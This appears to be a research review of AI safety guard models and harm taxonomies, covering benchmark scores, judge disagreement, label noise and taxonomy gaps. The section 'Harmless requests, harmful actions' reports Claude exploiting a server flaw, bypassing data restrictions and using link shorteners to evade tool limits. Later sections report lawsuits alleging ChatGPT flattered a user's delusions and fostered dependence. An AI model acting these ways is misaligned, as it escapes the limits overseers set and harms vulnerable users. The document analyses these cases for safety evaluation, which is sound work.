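The high scores are less impressive given that 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A guard that flagged every text would have 76.6% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 of about 87, which is higher than the average of any guard tested. Choosing a guard from these results would also require knowing how often it flags harmless texts.

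### Testing guards on other organisations' rules

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the *POLY-GUARD* dataset from real policies instead of a general list of harms. The dataset is also called PolyGuard and GuardSet-X, and is unrelated to the PolyGuard model that Chua's team tested. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity, and used GPT-4o to extract over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that broke particular rules, and the researchers had matching harmless texts written on the same subjects. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples.

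On the Instagram data, the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Most guards have a category for hate, while few of the taxonomies described so far name impersonation. Across social media, precision was 70.1% and recall 47.9%, so the guards missed more than half of the violations. A guard built for chatbots may be applying its own policy correctly when it allows a fake profile, but it would still enforce a platform's rules badly.

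The table gives some of the F1 scores from other areas. The GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard | Messaging platforms | Finance | GDPR | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 6.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 66.4 | 80.2 |
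| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 78.2 | 85.0 |

Because the researchers paired unsafe texts with safe ones, a guard that guessed at random would have an F1 score of about 50. The small version of Llama Guard 3 scored between 46 and 52 in all 12 areas and sub-areas the study reports, so its verdicts may have been little better than chance. Llama Guard 4 scored far below 50 on the GDPR because it flagged only 3.4% of the violations. A developer worried about false alarms might still prefer it to random guessing, despite its lower F1 score.

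Kang and colleagues found that newer guards in the same series cover more kinds of risk but can do worse on common ones. Some of the losses are smaller than they look. In finance, Llama Guard 2's recall of 82.8% and F1 of 64.6 imply a precision of about 53%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, it would have flagged nearly three-quarters of the safe ones, so its lead over Llama Guard 4 came largely from flagging most texts, safe or unsafe. On the GDPR, Llama Guard 2's precision works out to about 69%, so the fall in F1 from 64.4 to 6.0 looks like a real loss of coverage.

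### Three judges, the same answers

Many safety tests use a guard model to decide whether an answer is harmful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard in this role. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to consult, and had all three guards label every answer.

Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. The three judges flagged similar shares of answers, from 14% to 20%, but often flagged different ones. For each pair that included ShieldGemma, the flag rates and kappas imply that both judges flagged only about 40% of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

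The disagreement varied by subject. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge flagged, for some of the 20 kinds of harm.

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
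| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma checks four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them mentions fraud, which probably explains why ShieldGemma flagged almost none of it. It would presumably pass the phishing email too. Chua and colleagues had matched its "dangerous content" policy to all misconduct, including fraud and hacking, and these results suggest that the match was too broad. A missing category can't explain every gap, since Llama Guard covers violent crimes but flagged far fewer answers about assault than the others did.

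Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if at least two judges flagged it. This reduces the effect of one judge's random mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a harm missing from a judge's taxonomy. The vote is more lenient on fraud than on chemical weapons because ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so both other judges have to flag it, whereas any two of the three can flag an answer about chemical weapons. One remedy would be to count only judges whose taxonomies cover the harm in question.

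Indira Saravanan and Fraser read some of the answers that had passed and found some that probably should have been flagged, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes. Broad trends were similar whichever judge they used, so the choice of judge matters more for scores on particular harms than for large differences between test conditions.

Systems also differ on hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven moderation systems and concluded that the choice of system fundamentally determines the outcome. Since the six definitions in the Cisco study produced nearly the same labels, these differences probably come more from the systems' training and thresholds than from the wording of their categories.

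### Mismatch, wrong labels or a different unit?

A guard can disagree with a dataset's label because the two use different taxonomies, because the label is wrong, or because the guard and the annotators judged different parts of the conversation. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 systems on eight datasets, and the results show signs of all three. Its own system, also called CourtGuard, searches policy documents for passages relevant to an answer. One language-model agent then argues that the answer is dangerous, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict.

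The table shows F1 scores for six of the systems. The average covers all eight datasets.

| System | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 85 | 64 | 49 | 75 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 19 | 23 | 24 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 88 | 88 | 53 | 84 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 88 | 70 | 32 | 78 |
| gpt-oss (20B) with a simple judging prompt | 91 | 78 | 48 | 81 |
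| CourtGuard, using gpt-oss (20B) | 91 | 85 | 58 | 86 |

Llama Guard 4 did much worse on BeaverTails than on its sibling dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that at least two-thirds of the BeaverTails sample had unsafe labels, and that Llama Guard 4 missed at least about a third of those. Some of the misses could come from differences in taxonomy, because BeaverTails counts pranks and strong opinions about eating dog meat as unsafe, and Llama Guard has no obvious category for either.

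Other misses could come from wrong labels, since BeaverTails annotators disagreed on about 18% of items. Suleymanov and colleagues say CourtGuard uncovered label noise in existing benchmarks. But the policy documents they give as examples come from OpenAI and MLCommons, so CourtGuard could reject a BeaverTails label that correctly follows the BeaverTails rules. A cleaner check is to have people relabel the items under the dataset's own rules. If they still call an item unsafe, the taxonomies differ, but if they call it safe, the original label was probably a mistake.

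One example in RabakBench would be hard to settle even this way. Chua and colleagues write that people in Singapore recognise a phrase about jumping onto the train tracks as ordinary frustration, and that most guards wrongly flag it as self-harm. But their instructions to the labelling models list a sentence with that phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so flagging it would be correct under the instructions but an error according to the paper's discussion.

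Whether labels apply to prompts or responses probably matters most for ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, where none of the 21 systems scored above 58. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a study of another guard, treats ToxicChat as a test of prompt classification, but CourtGuard was designed to judge responses. A system that correctly calls a polite refusal safe would then disagree with the label if the prompt was toxic. Scores for the two tasks aren't comparable even when a guard is designed for both. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) found that responses were harder to classify than prompts for guards of the same size, on all three benchmarks that label both.

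Scores also depend on the choice of items and the settings. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard scored 63.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 83.3 on BeaverTails, whereas Llama Guard 4 scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF. This reversal may reflect different samples as well as different guards. *Safety Reconstructed* kept only PKU-SafeRLHF prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, so a guard couldn't succeed by reacting to the prompt alone.

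The two sizes of ShieldGemma also ranked differently in the two studies. The 2B version averaged higher than the 9B version in the CourtGuard study (42 against 15), but the 9B version did better in every area that Kang's team tested. Taxonomy probably doesn't explain the reversal, since both sizes have the same four policies. Differences in prompts or thresholds are more plausible.

Converting every dataset's labels to safe or unsafe, as *Safety Reconstructed* did, hides most of these differences. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which draws on seven benchmarks, also uses yes-or-no verdicts but doesn't treat the benchmarks as one universal policy. To check the labels, its researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel the content under a published policy without seeing the original labels. The study also reports false alarms and missed harm separately, since overall accuracy combines them. One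 model flagged 85% of the harmless content, while another missed 54% of the harmful content. *Safety-Flag* found that dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harm outside the areas their documentation covered.

### Guards that take a policy as input

Some newer guards read a written policy along with each item, so a developer can change the categories by editing the policy. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists gpt-oss-safeguard and one of NVIDIA's guards among those that accept user-defined categories, and Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among those that don't. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse to diagnose. The company would have to retrain a fixed guard that flags all medical advice, but would only need to write new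 instructions for a guard that reads policies.

OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its open model gpt-oss to reason about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. The gaming company Roblox took a different approach with Roblox Guard 1.0. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 384,000 examples from public datasets and its own synthetic data.

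GuardZoo merged the categories of its source datasets, but Nandwana and colleagues kept each dataset's original labels and treated every category as a separate task, so the guard had to learn to apply whichever definition it received. They also had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations based on each dataset's definitions, and they varied the order of the explanation, verdict and category so that the guard wouldn't depend on one format.

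Nandwana and colleagues say the guard generalises to unseen taxonomies and report leading results on ToxicChat and BeaverTails. The BeaverTails result is weak evidence for this, because BeaverTails was one of the three public datasets in the training mixture. ToxicChat wasn't one of them, so it is a fairer test.

The new evaluation set applies Roblox's own policy, which also supplied the definitions for the synthetic training data. Some of the policy's rules are specific to the platform, such as those against soliciting donations or directing users to other sites. Policy experts labelled the responses by hand, which is a strength, but the set contains only five examples each for scams and donations and one for intellectual property. These are too few to show whether the guard follows those rules reliably.

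Results from other teams are mixed. On RabakBench, gpt-oss-safeguard was given the benchmark's taxonomy but scored slightly lower on average than Qwen3Guard, which used its own fixed list. On the Singlish texts, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 68.0 for insults but 14.3 for legal misconduct, although it had the definitions of both. In the CourtGuard study, it had a lower average than the ordinary gpt-oss model with a simple judging prompt. These datasets mostly cover familiar harms, so their scores may barely reflect a model's ability to follow an unusual rule.

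To test a less familiar policy, Suleymanov and colleagues gave CourtGuard rules on Wikipedia vandalism and 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The system can therefore do a new task without retraining, but it may not have relied on the rules, because a language model can recognise much vandalism without them. A stricter test would reverse one rule, for example to allow profanity after forbidding it, and check whether only the relevant verdicts changed. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) presents a related benchmark, with texts that break several rules at once and rules that vary by context.

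A policy also doesn't specify how strictly a guard should apply it. Two companies can both forbid violent content but disagree about whether to block a crime novel. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that guards that do well at one level of strictness can do substantially worse at another. Its own guard gives each item a risk score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. The developer still has to write definitions clear enough that the guard doesn't fall back on what it learned in training. If the policy has no rule for a harm, a guard that follows the policy will let that harm through.

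### Choosing the better of two readings

Developers publish many of the comparisons between guards, and small choices can favour their own products. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a third label, "Controversial", for borderline cases. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a computer chip, compares its developers' guards with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the developers counted "Controversial" both as unsafe and as safe, and kept the better score. They note that Qwen's developers report results the same way.

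Suppose a guard scores 80 and 70 under the two readings on one benchmark, and 65 and 85 on another. Choosing the better reading each time gives an average of 82.5, but a customer who must choose one reading in advance would get 72.5 or 77.5. *HaloGuard 2.0* avoids this by using one rule for all its benchmarks, though it scores the guard it started from under whichever single rule suited that guard best.

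Guards with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often they flag harmless content, which is the difference that matters most for over-refusal. In *Exstill*, Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one point of the 4B version of Qwen3Guard on all four of the report's combined F1 scores, but it flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

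## Which harms do the lists miss?

A safety dataset can miss a harm because its taxonomy has no category for the harm, because the relevant category has few examples, or because the harm develops over many messages and no single message reveals it.

Each gap needs a different remedy. ShieldGemma has no policy on fraud, so its developer would have to write one. BeaverTails has categories for child abuse and animal abuse but too few prompts in either. Neither remedy would work for emotional dependence on a chatbot, because it develops slowly. An annotator who sees one question and one answer at a time would rarely have a reason to mark it, even if the form listed it.

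A category can also have enough requests but too few ways of wording them. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested each harmful request in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, a single wording revealed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed together, and three wordings revealed 85%. The single-wording figure ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study tried only five wordings, so a single wording probably reveals an even smaller share of the total unsafe behaviour.

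### How a missing category stays hidden

A harm with no test prompts can't lower a model's safety score. Suppose a model handles 98% of requests safely in each of 14 categories and fails every request about a fifteenth harm. It scores 98% on a test that covers only the 14 categories, but 91.5% on a test that gives all 15 harms equal weight, and the developer will probably investigate the lower score.

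A harm missing from a taxonomy is hardest to notice when the same taxonomy supplies the categories for both the training data and the test. Monitoring real conversations may not reveal it, because a guard model built on that taxonomy can label harmful conversations safe. A user, journalist or regulator may have to notice the problem first.

Scores on the listed harms are sometimes a rough guide to how a model handles the missing ones. For example, refusal of ordinary chat requests carries over to held-out categories. Tests of agents are less reassuring. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful tasks, prompt injection and misbehaviour in pursuit of a goal. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.10, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs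 of benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks used only 50 tasks per model, so random error could explain part of the disagreement. Still, a developer could not have used a model's rank on one of these tests to predict its rank on the others.

### Five datasets on one map

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps by comparing prompts directly, without using the datasets' category labels. They studied Aegis 2.0, AILuminate, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and a dataset from the company Gretel. Their sample-size calculation called for 1,635 prompts from each, or 8,175 in all.

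The method had four steps:

1. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts that have similar meanings.
2. A program called UMAP reduced each list to two numbers, so that every prompt became a point on a flat map.
3. A clustering method called k-means divided the points into groups.
4. GPT-4 read four prompts from each group and named the group, using the Aegis 2.0 categories.

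To choose the settings, Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score. For one prompt it is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the prompt's average distance from the other prompts in its cluster, and b is its average distance from the prompts in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means the prompt lies on the boundary between two clusters. The best settings gave an average of 0.470. A prompt with that score is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one, so the clusters are distinct but not sharply separated.

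Six clusters gave the highest silhouette score, although a second method suggested five. GPT-4's labels for the clusters included hate, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The datasets covered these harms unevenly, with Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. A developer who used only one of these datasets could therefore have many examples of one harm and few of another.

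However, those two datasets also have by far the longest prompts, with medians over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three. Some of the apparent difference in subject could therefore be a difference in length or style. The researchers also used a confidence level of 85% instead of the usual 95%, which makes chance findings more likely.

The number of clusters is a poor measure of how many kinds of harm exist. K-means puts every prompt into some cluster, so it would group a rare harm with only 20 prompts into a larger cluster nearby. GPT-4 had the option of naming a cluster "Other" but never used it. Most importantly, the map contains only prompts someone has already written. If all five datasets lack prompts about emotional dependence, the map won't show that they are missing.

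### Do the lists work in other languages?

Many safety tests for other languages started in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found many that relied entirely on machine translation of existing tests. The datasets covered 111 languages, but Chinese appeared 22 times and Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog only once each.

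Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, argue that adding languages to a test doesn't ensure that it covers local harms. They scored 37 benchmarks on nine features, including whether the harm categories came from local sources or a Western taxonomy, and found limited use of local categories. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, those with little digital text or few research tools. Nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks did, which suggests that collecting such data is feasible.

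The criticism of translation needs some qualification, because only two of the 37 benchmarks were translated in full, and 25 combined several sources of data. The scores are also rough. When a second author rescored 12 benchmarks on the same three-point scale, the two authors gave identical scores only 51% of the time.

A model can miss a harm because of how a request is worded or because no category covers it. *SalamahBench* has 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It argues that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health, religion or honour indirectly, which can mislead guard models trained on translated data. It found that a model's results in standard Arabic didn't predict how its safety would change in dialect, though the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Because SalamahBench keeps the 12 MLCommons categories, it can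 show that a model misses a listed harm in Moroccan Arabic, but not that the list lacks a harm that matters in Morocco.

There is also evidence that English lists transfer well. In *A Taxonomy of Safety*, Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues (2026) merged existing lists into a two-level taxonomy and translated datasets covering all its top-level categories into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers reviewed some of the translations and found no major cultural mismatches.

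This is compatible with the criticism because an Italian reviewer can confirm that a translated phishing email is harmful in Italy, but has no reason to mention a harm that isn't among the translated examples. The four languages also come from European countries with fairly similar laws and customs, so the result may not extend to Bengali or Swahili. And a category can apply in another country even if the examples miss how people there express it. Self-harm is a concern in Singapore as well as in the United States, but a translated English prompt won't contain the Singlish phrase about train tracks that guard models misclassify.

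In a better test, researchers would ask people in each country to describe the harms that concern them before showing them any list. The researchers would then try to file those harms under the existing categories. The share that didn't fit would be a direct estimate of how much the list misses.

### Harms that build up over a conversation

Neither BeaverTails, from 2023, nor AILuminate has a category for reinforcing a user's delusions or for emotional dependence. Do-Not-Answer, a test set also from 2023, has a category for mental health crises and overreliance on chatbots, but its prompts are single questions, so it can't measure how dependence develops.

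OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for new models. It already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) illustrates why these harms are hard to label. The lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o confirmed a man's belief that he was Jesus Christ, partly by telling him that "doubt is part of the journey". An annotator who saw only that sentence could take it for advice to a nervous student. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot promised to be with him "forever and always", and that when he asked for help, it said it wasn't going anywhere instead of giving him a crisis line. The plaintiff's lawyers chose the excerpts that support these allegations.

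A group of state attorneys general had raised similar concerns before. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General published, they warned 13 AI companies about sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the group asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to build dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't eight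 independent investigations. California filed its own suit in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reply to the states describes two kinds of protection. One is a set of safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, all of which a reviewer can often recognise in a single message. The other is break reminders, which respond to how long someone has been using the chatbot. Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends falls between the two, because a reviewer could find evidence of it in one reply but stronger evidence in a pattern of replies.

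Even with a good label, a developer would still have to decide what the model should do. Refusing to talk to a lonely or deluded user could make things worse, so the developer needs rules about how to reply as well as what to decline. Responding to another lawsuit, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* that it has kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards support in the real world. Training and testing this behaviour requires annotators to read long stretches of conversation, which takes more time and leaves more room for disagreement than judging one answer.

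### Harmless requests, harmful actions

An agent can also do harm while carrying out a harmless request. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

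A taxonomy of harmful requests is of little use here, because the request may contain nothing to refuse, and the model then has to refuse a particular step instead. Whether a step is harmful can also depend on the agent's permissions. Opening a shortened link is normally fine, for example, so an annotator would need to know about the limit it was meant to evade to recognize it as harmful. ATBench partly addresses this problem by labelling what the agent did wrong separately from the resulting harm.

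### Teaching a guard to notice what is missing

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model to recognise when no harm category fits. The model reads text and images, and its instructions include a taxonomy. The full taxonomy has 11 categories and 28 subcategories, but the researchers randomly removed some of these from the instructions during training. The model had to choose the right category if it was still listed, and otherwise report that nothing fitted and suggest a name for the missing category.

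For an unsafe item, the model earned 0.5 points for correctly deciding whether any listed category fitted. Choosing the right category earned another 0.5. A suggested name earned up to 0.5, depending on how close its meaning was to a prepared list of synonyms for the missing category:

name reward = (similarity − 0.7) / (2 × 0.3)

A name with a similarity of 0.85 to the closest synonym received a reward of 0.25, and one with a similarity of 0.7 received none. The researchers also calculated a reward from the average similarity to all the synonyms, with a lower threshold, and used whichever reward was higher.

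The guard was tested on several taxonomies after half the categories had been removed at random. The table gives some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter version, with F1 for detecting that no category fitted and a score from 0 to 100 for the names the guard suggested.

| Taxonomy | Noticing: ProGuard | Noticing: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Noticing: GPT-4o-mini | Naming: ProGuard | Naming: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
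|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 67.9 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 63.1 | 43.2 | 51.1 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 66.9 | 19.4 | 57.1 | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| ProGuard's own (text) | 56.9 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 11.3 |

ProGuard was clearly better at detecting items that fit none of the remaining categories than the two general models, which tended to force unsafe items into one of them. GPT-4 may have done the same in the clustering study, where it never used "Other". But ProGuard's scores are still modest. If half the test items belonged to the removed categories, a guard that always answered "nothing fits" would have an F1 of about 67. The names given to the missing categories were often poor too, with average scores between 6 and 33 across all seven test sets.

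The test is also easier than finding a new harm. The removed categories were missing from ProGuard's instructions, but its training had included harms such as fraud and self-harm. Every item in this part of the test was also already known to be unsafe. In use, ProGuard categorizes only the items it flags as unsafe, so a friendly reply that feeds a delusion could pass without being categorized.

### What an open category costs

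An open category, such as the "Other" option in Aegis 2.0, can catch harms that no list names, but it makes the labels less consistent. One annotator might write "romance scam" and another "emotional manipulation" about the same conversation, and nobody can count the two together until someone decides whether they mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues used lists of synonyms, but nobody can prepare synonyms for a harm they haven't thought of yet.

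The three models that labelled ProGuard's data using its fixed taxonomy had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.7. There is no comparable figure for names that annotators invent. People agreed with the scoring formula more than 80% of the time about which of two suggested names was better, but this doesn't show how often two annotators would come up with the same name. An open-ended option also lets annotators label things as harmful merely because they dislike them, and a model trained on those labels could refuse more harmless requests.

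Flags for unlisted harms are less reliable when those harms are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a harm that no list names, and a detector catches 60% of these but flags 5% of all other conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 60 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one flag in 84 would be correct. Training a model to refuse based on those flags would be a mistake. But a team looking for new harms could group the flagged conversations by subject, read a sample from each group, and add a category when the same problem kept appearing.

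Developers can therefore keep a fixed list for training and scoring, and use an open category to find harms the list misses. Reviewers of the open category would need to see whole conversations, though, or they would still miss the kind of dependence the states describe in their lawsuits.
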